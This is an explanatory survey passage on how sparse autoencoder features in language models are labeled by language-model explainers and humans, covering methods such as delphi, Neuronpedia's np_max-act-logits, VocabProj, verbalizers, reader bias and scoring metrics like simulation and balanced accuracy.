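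The instructions also limit what a label can express. The explainer must write a short description, may not list possible interpretations, and needn't mention uninformative examples. A feature with two unrelated uses therefore tends to get a single phrase, and so does a feature with no discernible use. One stray label on Neuronpedia gives a rare view of the second case, because it consists of the explainer's unfinished reasoning. Neuronpedia lists "Lookout", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG" among the tokens on which that feature is most active. The explainer tried one theory after another and restated its rules, which included a limit of 3 to 20 words and several banned phrasings, but no way to answer that there was no pattern. If the explainer had returned only a label, the page would probably show a confident phrase.

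Paulo and colleagues found that asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering brought no significant improvement with Llama 3.1 70B and took considerably longer. Having the explainer test and revise its label, as people do by hand, seems more promising. OpenAI's summary, in AI Singapore's repost, describes asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own label, measuring the neuron's activations on them, and having GPT-4 revise the label based on the results. This raised the scores. More recent systems use agents that propose, test and refine labels in a loop. These loops need new model runs for every feature, which is presumably why labeling in one step is still standard for millions of features.

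### What the explainer receives

The methods differ mainly in the evidence they put in front of the explainer. Bills and colleagues list every token on its own line, with its activation beside it. In that format, one of the idioms above looks like this:

```
he      0
was     0
over    5
the     6
moon    9
```

Neuronpedia's method oai_token-act-pair, which produced the doubtful label of feature 26625, follows this design. Delphi keeps the passage whole and marks the active tokens in place, which is closer to ordinary text. The activation values seem to matter little, since the labels' scores hardly changed when Paulo and colleagues left them out. The choice of passages matters more, because labels written from only the strongest activations tend to be narrower.

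Both formats emphasize the active tokens, which is a problem when a feature's main effect is on the next token. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced the method np_max-act-logits for this case. The explainer receives short stretches of text around the strongest activations, along with three lists: the token at each peak, the token immediately after each peak, and the feature's top promoted tokens. If the tokens after the peaks have a pattern, the explainer should answer "say" plus the pattern. The prompt also bans padding such as "tokens related to", so that labels fit into a crowded diagram.

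Lin gives two cases where this made a clear difference. The older method had labelled one feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The feature's top promoted tokens were all city names, and the new label is "cities". The other feature was labelled "citation numbers", and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better with the older method. In each of the passages, the token after the peak was "8", so the new label is "say 8". The promoted tokens didn't help here because they were unrelated to the number 8.

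Both are features of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict the output of one part of a layer from that part's input, instead of rebuilding a single vector. Its features also have activating passages and promoted tokens, and people read them the same way.

Lin concedes that the method may do worse on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because the labels are so short and the explainer often works from lists of tokens. Lin adds that nobody at Neuronpedia had yet found an example of this and asks readers to send one in, but that is not much of a test. Another weakness is that the label can depend on which model writes it. Neuronpedia's page for *np_max-act-logits* shows two labels for one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, "con" from Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from GPT-4.1 nano. The passage beside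 both labels is about a study population that researchers "non-consecutively included". The first label apparently describes a fragment of a word, and the second describes the subject of the text. The fragment is probably the better label because the layer is so early.

Neuronpedia has since added np_acts-logits-general, a method that gives stronger explainers similar evidence with fewer instructions and examples. Neither method is obviously always better, since the newer one produced the unfinished reasoning described above.

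EleutherAI had already tried giving the explainer more evidence in 2024, including promoted tokens, and found no significant gain. The models tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. This does not contradict Lin's result, because EleutherAI averaged over many features and scored each label by how well it predicts where the feature is active, whereas Lin shows individual cases where the extra evidence helped.

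A correct label about a feature's output can easily get a low score from a method like EleutherAI's. EleutherAI describes such a feature in Pythia, one of its small language models. The feature is active on assorted function words and punctuation marks, in which the explainer found no clear pattern, but the tokens it promotes most include "her", "she" and "herself". Given those tokens, the explainer correctly revised its label to mention female pronouns. But to score the new label, a scorer would have to guess where in a text Pythia is likely to predict a female pronoun.

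### Labels based on a feature's effects

Some features are hard to describe simply by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the passages that activate it have no obvious pattern. It makes sense to describe such a feature by its effect instead.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of labeling a feature from its effect on the model's output. Neither needs passages that activate the feature. VocabProj gives the explainer, the language model that writes the label, only the tokens that the feature direction promotes or suppresses most. This takes a single matrix multiplication per feature, but it misses everything that happens in later layers. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short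 random passages, fixes the feature at a high activation, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most. This includes the effects of later layers but requires a few runs of the model.

To test the labels, the researchers amplified a feature while the model wrote, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the label. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. For residual stream SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels from activating passages, 57% with labels from VocabProj, and 55% with labels from TokenChange. The researchers also tested whether the labels predicted what activates a feature. A language model wrote some sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and others that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group had a higher average activation.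 Only about 57% of the labels from passages passed this lenient test, compared with 67% when the explainer received both the passages and the promoted tokens.

One of their examples shows why combining the passages with the promoted tokens can help. The feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, and it promotes tokens related to war. Someone who saw only the passages might label it "business rivalry", and someone who saw only the tokens would think of battlefields. The passages and tokens together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

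Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared by hand the labels from passages and from VocabProj for 100 features. In 41 cases the two labels were similar. In 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23 the VocabProj label was a more general version of the label from passages. In the remaining 13 the labels had no clear connection. Since the sample included only labels that had passed both tests, disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

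Labels based on effects can also describe features that lack examples. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large Gemma 2 9B dictionary never activated on 10 million tokens of web text. The share fell to 1% on a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, so a feature without examples may activate on other text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and wrote prompts based on the tokens each feature affects. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of those from another part of the layer. About three quarters of the successful prompts consisted of one ordinary token after the marker that opens a text. One activation on such a short, unusual prompt shows that the feature isn't dead, but it doesn't confirm the label.

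These methods work only for features whose effects can be named using the model's vocabulary. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text, for example, may not promote any tokens that indicate what it does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that their test of effects was fairly noisy and that the labels were sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

| Method | Text that the explainer receives | Evidence about the output |
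|---|---|---|
| Token and activation pairs, after Bills and colleagues | activating passages, with a number for every token | none |
| delphi, by Paulo and colleagues | 40 passages of 32 tokens, with active tokens marked | none |
| np_max-act-logits, by Lin | 24 tokens around each peak | ten promoted tokens, and the token after each peak |
| VocabProj, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues | none | 50 promoted and 50 suppressed tokens |
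| TokenChange, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues | none | 20 tokens raised and 20 lowered by amplifying the feature |

### Labels straight from the feature direction

A language model can also label a feature without passages or lists of tokens, if researchers insert the feature directly into the model's activations. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried this in *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024). According to Paulo and colleagues, Kharlapenko's team asked a model what a placeholder token meant and inserted the feature into the residual stream at that token, and the model produced text related to the feature. More recent attempts use models specially trained to describe activations.

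One such tool, the natural language autoencoder, was originally built to describe whole activation vectors rather than label individual features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models at Anthropic for this purpose. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into text, and the other, the reconstructor, has to recover the vector from that text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. The pair resembles an SAE, with a paragraph of English in place of the sparse list of features. Training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, although they became more informative as training went on.

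The descriptions can also be wrong. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitoring on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. That assessment is about reading a working model's activations, which the tools were trained to do, whereas labelling SAE features is further from their training.

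Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B a single feature direction instead of a whole activation vector. It produced passable labels for some features, and a few were close to the labels an ordinary explainer had written. This is surprising because the verbalizer had learned to describe activation vectors, which are normally sums of many directions. Lin and Chanin call the experiment very unscientific and say that they have "no idea why this (sometimes) works". They also tried the reverse, giving existing labels to the reconstructor, but the vectors it returned were almost never close to the feature directions.

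They still see practical advantages in the verbalizer. It is cheaper to run than a frontier model, and it doesn't require arbitrary decisions about which passages and lists to include in a prompt. But its output is best treated as a guess to check against the feature's examples.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to label features. They added the feature direction to a Gemma 3 model's activations at the end of a fixed prompt, which closes with "The target concept is:", and trained the later layers to complete the sentence with the right label. The prompt is the same for every feature, so the model's only information about the feature is the direction.

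Meng and colleagues took their training labels from Neuronpedia and first checked their quality. Of 200 random features from one SAE on Gemma 3 27B, 155 had top passages with no coherent pattern. Among the other 45, they judged the existing label accurate for 23, so only 11.5% of the features had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. This is a poor result for anyone who searches Neuronpedia by label, though it comes from a single dictionary of 262,000 features at one layer, and the share may be quite different elsewhere. They then used a language model to filter out incoherent features and bad labels, and trained on up to 48,000 of the remaining pairs.

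Their best model agreed with the existing label for 52 to 56% of unseen features from across the dictionary, up from under 2% before training. All of these features had passed a similar filter. The judge was lenient, accepting labels that were only broader or narrower than the original. Agreement was much lower in late layers, at around 25% for layer 53.

The model may well repeat errors in the labels it learned from, so a description that matches a label isn't necessarily correct. But those labels came from activating passages, which the model never receives, so it must be getting a good deal of information from the direction itself to match them half the time. It can also describe combined features. When Meng and colleagues added together a feature for river names and one for overflowing, the model's description was "river overflow".

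The trained model's labels are sometimes closer to the evidence than Neuronpedia's, at least in the cases that Meng and colleagues selected. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model labels it "forever", which is the token where the activation peaks in passage after passage.

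## How the reader's choices shape the label

Two people can read the same feature page carefully and choose different labels. Suppose the passages that activate a feature most strongly all come from enthusiastic reviews of Italian restaurants, with the dish names shaded. "Italian food", "dishes in restaurant reviews" and "things the writer enjoyed" all fit these passages, so neither reader has made a mistake.

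When people call feature labels subjective, they may mean either of two different problems. A reader who expects a pattern may find one in passages that have nothing relevant in common. Researchers may also label features well but show only the most striking ones, which gives a false impression of the rest.

The remedies differ too. If several labels fit, more passages, such as reviews of Thai restaurants, can help the reader choose between them. More passages do little for a reader who sees patterns everywhere. That reader needs a control, such as sets of random passages mixed in with the real ones. To avoid selective reporting, researchers need to report on a random sample of features, however good the individual labels are.

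Rival explanations also occur on a larger scale. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams who explained how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but they contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that without agreed criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or rely on personal preference. The label for a single feature depends heavily on choices that the reader, or whoever built the page, makes before anyone writes it.

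### The text searched

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest demonstration of how much the text matters, though it predates SAE labels. The researchers used BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to turn each of about 625,000 sentences into a list of 768 numbers, and treated each position in the list as a neuron. To find out what a neuron responds to, they read the ten sentences with the highest values at that position.

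The label for neuron 221 depended on which texts a reader looked at. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each collection supported a confident label, but the three labels had nothing obvious in common.

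The researchers tested how general this was by annotating the top ten sentences for 25 random neurons and 33 random directions, along with 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
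|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, although a random direction isn't expected to represent anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the ten that lie furthest along any direction are often neighbours with a common topic or style. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbours change with the collection. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Many of these patterns, though real, describe a cluster of sentences rather than the neuron.

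Some meanings did carry over between collections. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted common words in each band. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. This happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance.

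The result probably doesn't transfer fully to SAE features. BERT's neurons have a value for every sentence, whereas an SAE feature is off on nearly all tokens. The feature's page also shows exactly where it is on. Drawing examples from varied text offers some protection too. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes this argument for neurons that predict particular next tokens. The prompts that activated those neurons most strongly came from at least two parts of the Pile, a collection built from many smaller ones. The paper notes that the illusion could return if a neuron peaked in only one kind of text. Since a feature page usually draws on a single collection, a careful reader would also run the feature on other text, such as novels or computer code.

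### The range of activations

Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, which a program can check for in every token. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% where the activation is above 5 and 25% where the feature is barely active.

Someone who read only the strongest passages would see almost no exceptions to the label "Arabic script", even though most of the weakest passages contradict it. The label is still good here, since even 25% is nearly 200 times the normal rate. Few features have such a clear test, so the reader normally has to judge whether the weak activations are noise or part of the meaning.

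Weaker activations are sometimes clearly part of a feature's meaning. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined features from one SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Delphi had labelled one of them "The phrase 'so far'", but human experts, who also tested their own sentences, found that it responds to "thus far" and "to date" too. The paper reports that the strongest examples often look clean, while the lower ranges, which contain more than 98% of all activations, look different and much noisier.

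### The width of the passage

The amount of text shown around a shaded token can change what the token appears to mean. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on the name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as addition, but not when the code defined it as multiplication. If the definition is fifty lines further up, a short passage shows only the function name, and "function names in code" seems a sensible label.

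Text after the shaded token can matter as well. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature for DNA sequences is also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the letters begin. A passage that stopped at the shaded token would show an apostrophe and a hyphen, and the reader might think that the feature also responds to punctuation. With three more letters, it is clear that the feature is helping the model predict DNA. (When the researchers switched the feature off, the model's predictions of the letters got worse.)

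Bricken and colleagues used passages of nine tokens in their automated tests, while delphi uses 32. Longer passages aren't always better, because they also contain more incidental text in which a reader can see a pattern.

### Inputs or outputs

A reader also has to choose whether to describe the text that activates a feature or what the feature makes the model predict. For another feature in their sample, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that delphi's label described patterns in the input, while a human expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. They judged about 15% of the features they examined to be better described by their effect on the output. Both descriptions can be true of the same feature, and a label that gives only one should make clear which.

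People don't fully agree even on whether the descriptions of a feature's input side and output side match. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators compared these descriptions for 40 features and judged whether they were equivalent, shifted in meaning or had no clear link. They chose the same answer for 70% of the features, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.576 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more closely on whether the overall interpretation of a feature was plausible.

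### How general the wording is

Almost any set of passages fits both a narrow label and a broader one. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as instructions for web development. The paper's specially trained explainer produced a narrower label, which named the programming language Dart and specific items such as "package:flutter". Texts written to match the broad label did not activate the feature, while texts written to match the narrow one activated it strongly. In a second example, the rival labels were third-person singular verbs and the word "Hates" in film titles. A reader who saw only the film titles could defend either label, since "hates" is a third-person singular verb.

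These examples favour the narrow label, but a label can also be too detailed to use. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an 89-word label that listed individual days of the week and tokens in time ranges. They shortened it to 14 words about temporal information in formal event announcements. The short version is much easier to remember, but the reader has to decide what counts as formal.

Small differences in a label's wording can affect what researchers count. Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how many cities, chemical elements and other items have a feature of their own. A language model labeled the features most active on each item, and a person judged whether each label specifically indicated that item. Under their rule, a feature labeled "mentions of mid-20th century physicists" would not count as a feature for Richard Feynman, but it would just barely count if the label added "especially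 Richard Feynman". They say most cases were much clearer.

### Which features appear in the report

The examples in a paper are seldom a random sample. Bricken and colleagues call the features in their detailed case studies cherry-picked, because each feature's meaning had to be simple enough for a program to check. Templeton and colleagues say they chose the features in their main demonstration for their straightforward interpretations. Choosing examples this way is a reasonable way to show that clear features exist, but it provides little evidence of how common they are.

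*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) gives some idea of how much the selection of features can matter. Crowdworkers described features and rated their interpretability from 0 to 100. Random SAE features averaged 52.8. The 30 features with the largest estimated effect on a grammar task averaged 62.3, and the 30 with the largest effect on a task about people's professions averaged 81.5. The researchers chose those features for their effect, not their readability, so they weren't hiding bad examples. But someone who saw only the features for the professions task would think the dictionary was much more interpretable than someone who saw a random sample would.

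Even a random sample depends on which features the researchers removed first. Before rating their main dictionary of 4,096 features, Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 dead features and 292 that were active on less than one token in a million, together about 11% of the dictionary. They had a good reason, since they found almost none of the very rare features interpretable, but their result applies only to the remaining 89%.

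### How much human raters agree

Readers differ in how readily they see patterns. In the BERT study, at least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 patterns in 25, though they did not all read the same sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that some patterns may come more from an annotator's overactive imagination than from the sentences.

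As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Many of the resulting features responded to single words, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. The comparison was informal, but it counts against the idea that an expert can produce a convincing label for any feature.

Their main human study was more careful. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the activations and promoted tokens, and then awarded up to 14 points:

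- up to 5 for how well the most active tokens fit the interpretation
- up to 3 for how well the promoted tokens fit it, with a possible extra point if those that didn't fit had clearly smaller effects
- up to 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- up to 3 for how specific it was

(A perfect score for the promoted tokens rules out the extra point, so the maximum is 14 and not 15.)

The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Because the rating was blinded, a preference for features is unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the scale measures how easily one person arrived at a confident, specific and consistent interpretation, and six of its 14 points depend on how sure and how specific the rater was. A second reader might also have given a feature 12 while interpreting it differently.

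For each of their four demonstration features, Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text at each of about 1,000 activations matched a description of the feature. They checked some of the ratings by hand. This method applies one standard to far more text than a person could read, but it doesn't show whether a label is too broad. Any text about the Golden Gate Bridge is also about a bridge, so the label "bridges" would score at least as well as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers can detect this problem by checking whether the feature responds to other bridges, but Templeton and colleagues say they found this kind of test harder to do rigorously.

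Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, don't use labels. They show a reader five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature about equally strongly, and one does not activate it. They highlight the active tokens in those four and random tokens in the other. The reader has to pick the odd one out, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

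Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time with passages from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. So a person could recognise something in most of these features, and in many of them even at weaker activations.

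The test's main advantage is that the reader doesn't have to choose any wording, but it doesn't show what the reader recognised. With EleutherAI's "stop" feature, a reader could easily pick out the one passage without "stop" and never notice the negation. A reader might also spot the odd passage just because its highlighted tokens look arbitrary.

In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of its activations. When four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. If each feature had a single on-or-off meaning, it should have done so close to 20% of the time. A label based on the strongest passages may therefore describe something that is weaker or missing in the others.

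Few studies measure how much human raters agree with each other about SAE features. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had five people rate 150 features of one model and seven people rate 192 of another, but apparently only one person rated each feature. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers together inspected 30 features per SAE. They warn that they were probably overconfident about some features and missed abstract patterns in others. *C²R* (2026) had three annotators, but the agreement it reports is between people and GPT-5-mini.

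| Study | What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | whether ten sentences share a pattern (BERT neurons) | 2 | 92% |
| Bricken and colleagues | fit, confidence and specificity | 1 | none to measure |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | interpretable, maybe or not | apparently 1 | none to measure |
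| Paulo and Belrose | which passage is the odd one out | 2, for 40 features | correlation of 0.87 |
| *From Input to Output* | whether an interpretation is plausible | 2, for 40 features | rank correlation of 0.865 |
| *From Input to Output* | how the input and output sides relate | 2, for 40 features | 70% |

The high figures are encouraging, but they come from small samples, and the correlation of 0.87 is based on only three to five trials per feature. They also concern whether a feature is interpretable, or whether a given interpretation is plausible. People could agree perfectly that a feature is interpretable and still disagree about what it means. There seems to be no study that has two people label the same SAE features independently and measures how often their labels mean the same thing.

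### Feature 62551

An informal experiment described in a forum post produced two different labels for feature 62551 in an SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both labels. It based one on the five passages that activate the feature most strongly, and the other on a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma's activations at the token in each passage where the feature is most active.

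The label Claude produced from the passages was about pieces of the word "Redbubble" and common function words in instructions for using Redbubble, a website where people sell printed designs. The label it produced from the descriptions was about product listings and selling guides in e-commerce. The top three passages are about making money on Redbubble or setting up a shop there, but the fourth looks like the FAQ page of an online honey shop, which fits the e-commerce label better.

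Both labels fail further down the list. The seventh passage is a release note about a bug fix, and the eighth resembles an encyclopaedia article about Veerappan, an Indian bandit. These are still among the feature's strongest examples, so a reader can't dismiss them as noise from weak activations. A reader who stopped after five passages could still have chosen either label, but the next three cast doubt on both. The feature may respond to several unrelated things, or to some property of the text that neither label mentions.

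Across the experiment, labels based on passages tended to name concrete tokens, such as currency symbols, while those based on the autoencoder's descriptions more often mentioned syntax, such as phrases that need completing. Claude wrote both, so the difference in style presumably comes from the kind of evidence it received.

This feature comes from a single experiment with 40 features. The author picked it because its two labels were among the most dissimilar, so the two methods probably give closer labels for a typical feature. The example shows what can go wrong with five passages, but not how often that happens.

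### Limiting the reader's influence

The simplest safeguard is to read examples from the whole range of activations. Bricken and colleagues did this because many neurons that respond to several things seem to respond to one when people look only at the top examples. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also gave their five human raters examples from the full range. This removes the bias towards strong activations, but the reader still has to decide how to divide up the range.

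Suppose a feature's highest activation is 11 and 90% of its activations are below 1. Bricken and colleagues divide the range into 11 intervals of equal width and take the same number of examples from each, so about one example in 11 would come from below 1. Paulo and Belrose use tenths that contain equal numbers of activations, so nine examples in ten would come from below 1. The equal-width intervals are probably better for learning what the feature does when it matters most, while the tenths are better for learning what an activation usually means.

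Readers can also write down what should activate a feature before they look. *Exploring decomposability of SAE features* describes an exercise of this kind with Gemma 2 2B. ChatGPT broke each feature's supposed concept into five parts and wrote three phrases for each part before the researcher measured the activations. Predicting in advance makes it possible to find that a label is wrong, whereas a reader who writes the label afterwards can always adjust it to fit the passages. Someone still has to choose the phrases and decide how strong an activation counts as a success. If a label is about Italian food and all 15 phrases mention pasta, the test can't show whether the feature responds to risotto.

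Near misses are usually more informative than further examples of the same kind, because they can rule out labels that fit the evidence so far. Templeton and colleagues tested a feature that was active on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in a Python program. Similar bugs in C and Scheme also activated it, so it wasn't specific to Python. Typing errors in ordinary English did not, so it wasn't a general detector of misspellings. Division by zero did, so it wasn't limited to misspellings in code either. They concluded that the feature responds to a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not every kind.

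This method is limited because readers can test only the alternatives they think of. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, automate the search. They object that automatic labels are often too broad and don't account for features with several meanings. To test a label, they look for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the feature.

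The "stop" feature shows why the comparison text should resemble the activating passages. If a test compares those passages with random text, the label "the word 'stop'" will look excellent, because random text seldom contains the word. Sentences that contain "stop" without a negation are a much harder test. Sentences that leave the feature inactive can show that a label is too broad, but they can't show that a label such as "don't stop" is too narrow.

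Ma and colleagues also replace the single phrase with a structured label made of separate components, and they refine labels step by step, exploring alternatives in a tree. They report that both the format and the tree-based method improve the labels, and that tests with similar sentences expose biases in existing methods. With the structured format, the reader doesn't have to force several meanings into one phrase, but must still decide when two uses of a feature are different enough to need separate components. The same question arises in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which also allows several descriptions per feature.

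Falsification is especially useful when researchers have searched for an impressive kind of feature. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examine features that researchers select because they are more active on reasoning than on other text. Such features may respond only to cues that often accompany reasoning, such as the phrase "let me think". To test this, the team inserts tokens into text and uses a language model to help construct counterexamples. If a few inserted words activate a supposed reasoning feature in text that contains no reasoning, the label overstated what the feature represents.

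When several labels survive such tests, Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a criterion for choosing between them. They call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

Here $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true, and $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. Extra words in a label must therefore make the data probable enough to offset the complexity they add. The sample label "common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment", from delphi's prompt, rests on three cheerful passages. Suppose that half of all common idioms are cheerful. Each cheerful passage is then twice as probable under the full label as under "common idioms", so the three passages provide three bits of evidence for the full label. If the extra words add 20 bits of complexity, the full label is preferable only when there are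 more than 20 passages, all of them cheerful. The reader still has to estimate how many idioms are cheerful and how much complexity each word adds, and a different estimate could change which label is preferable.

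## How labels are scored, and what the scores miss

Researchers score published labels automatically, and few are ever checked by a reader trying to refute them. A language model called the scorer uses the label to predict where the feature is active in a set of test passages, without access to the feature's real activations. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score.

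The prediction task can take several forms, and the same label can do well in one and badly in another.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023 to score their neuron labels. The scorer reads the label and some passages and predicts an activation for every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$, over all the tokens of all the passages:

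$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

In the earlier idiom example, the feature's activations on the tokens of "he was over the moon" are 0, 0, 5, 6 and 9. Given the label "common idioms", a scorer might predict 0, 0, 8, 8 and 8, for a correlation of 0.93. Given the label "the word 'moon'", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 0.71. The second label is wrong, but it still scores fairly well on this passage because the feature's activation is highest on "moon". Passages with other idioms would lower its score.

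The choice of passages therefore matters. Random passages alone would be nearly useless, because a typical feature would be inactive in all of them. Researchers usually mix random passages with those that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues point out that this introduces a bias towards strong activations, which researchers accept because the mix lets them use fewer passages.

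Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each costs 3,600 dollars with Llama 3.1 70B, or 18,700 dollars if the scorer has to write out its predictions token by token. They estimate 600 to 700 dollars for the methods they propose instead.

### Detection, fuzzing and balanced accuracy

An SAE feature is almost always off. Paulo and colleagues put the share of relevant passages that activate a given feature at less than 0.01%. Most of the task is therefore predicting whether the feature is active, and predicting how strongly it activates matters less, so they treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier.

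In detection, the scorer reads the label and a set of whole passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marks are on the tokens where the feature is active in some passages and on other tokens in the rest.

A label that names the right tokens but not their context can do well in fuzzing and badly in detection. Suppose a feature is active on "the", but only in contracts, and its label is "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the scorer will accept the marks on "the" and reject marks on most other words. In detection, it will classify nearly every passage as activating the feature, because nearly all of them contain "the". Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

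A common way to turn the answers into a score is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages accepted}}{\text{all active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a fuzzing run that Neuronpedia stores for a GPT-2 small feature, with 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. If the scorer accepts 17 of the active passages (0.85) and rejects 4 of the inactive ones (0.80), its balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares, 0.825. A scorer that accepts every passage has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Plain accuracy hardly separates the two scorers, at 0.84 (21 of 25 passages) for the first and 0.80 (20 of 25) for the second.

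With this correction, the five inactive passages count for half the score. A mistake on one of them lowers the score by 0.1, compared with 0.025 for a mistake on an active passage. If a label lets the scorer reject 80% of inactive passages on average, the scorer will get all five right in about a third of runs and three or fewer right in about a quarter. A gap of 0.1 between two features, with one run each, is therefore weak evidence that one label is better.

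Some papers instead report the AUC, the probability that the scorer rates a random active passage above a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. When the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy.

Two labels from Paulo and colleagues illustrate the scale. The label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 in detection and 0.88 in fuzzing. Another, which begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56. Almost any sentence contains such a noun, so the label gave the scorer little help in identifying text that activates the feature.

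### Purity and the cheaper scores

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use a fourth score called purity, which they take from an evaluation framework called FADE. Purity works in the opposite direction from detection. The scorer rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept in the label, and the software discards the 1s as ambiguous. It then ranks the remaining passages by the feature's activation and computes the average precision:

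$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k} \frac{\text{concept passages among the top } k}{k}$$

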